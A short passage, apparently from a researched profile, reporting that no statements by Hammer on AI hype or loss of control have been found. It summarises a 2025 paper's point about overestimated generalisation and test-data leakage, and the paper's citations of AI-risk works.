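No statement by Hammer about hype has turned up either. The closest is a joint remark in the 2025 paper, where Ilievski and colleagues say that people overestimate how well large general-purpose models generalise. They partly blame developers who don't disclose their training data, because outsiders then can't rule out that test data leaked into it. This is a criticism of how people measure AI, and it would apply equally to very capable and weak models.

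The record also contains no statement by Hammer on loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system. The 2025 paper cites two well-known works on severe risks. It cites *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in a passage on legal frameworks such as the EU's AI Act, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) for the point that safe use requires AI to be aligned with humans. Neither citation commits the 25 authors, or Hammer, to a view on whether people could lose control.
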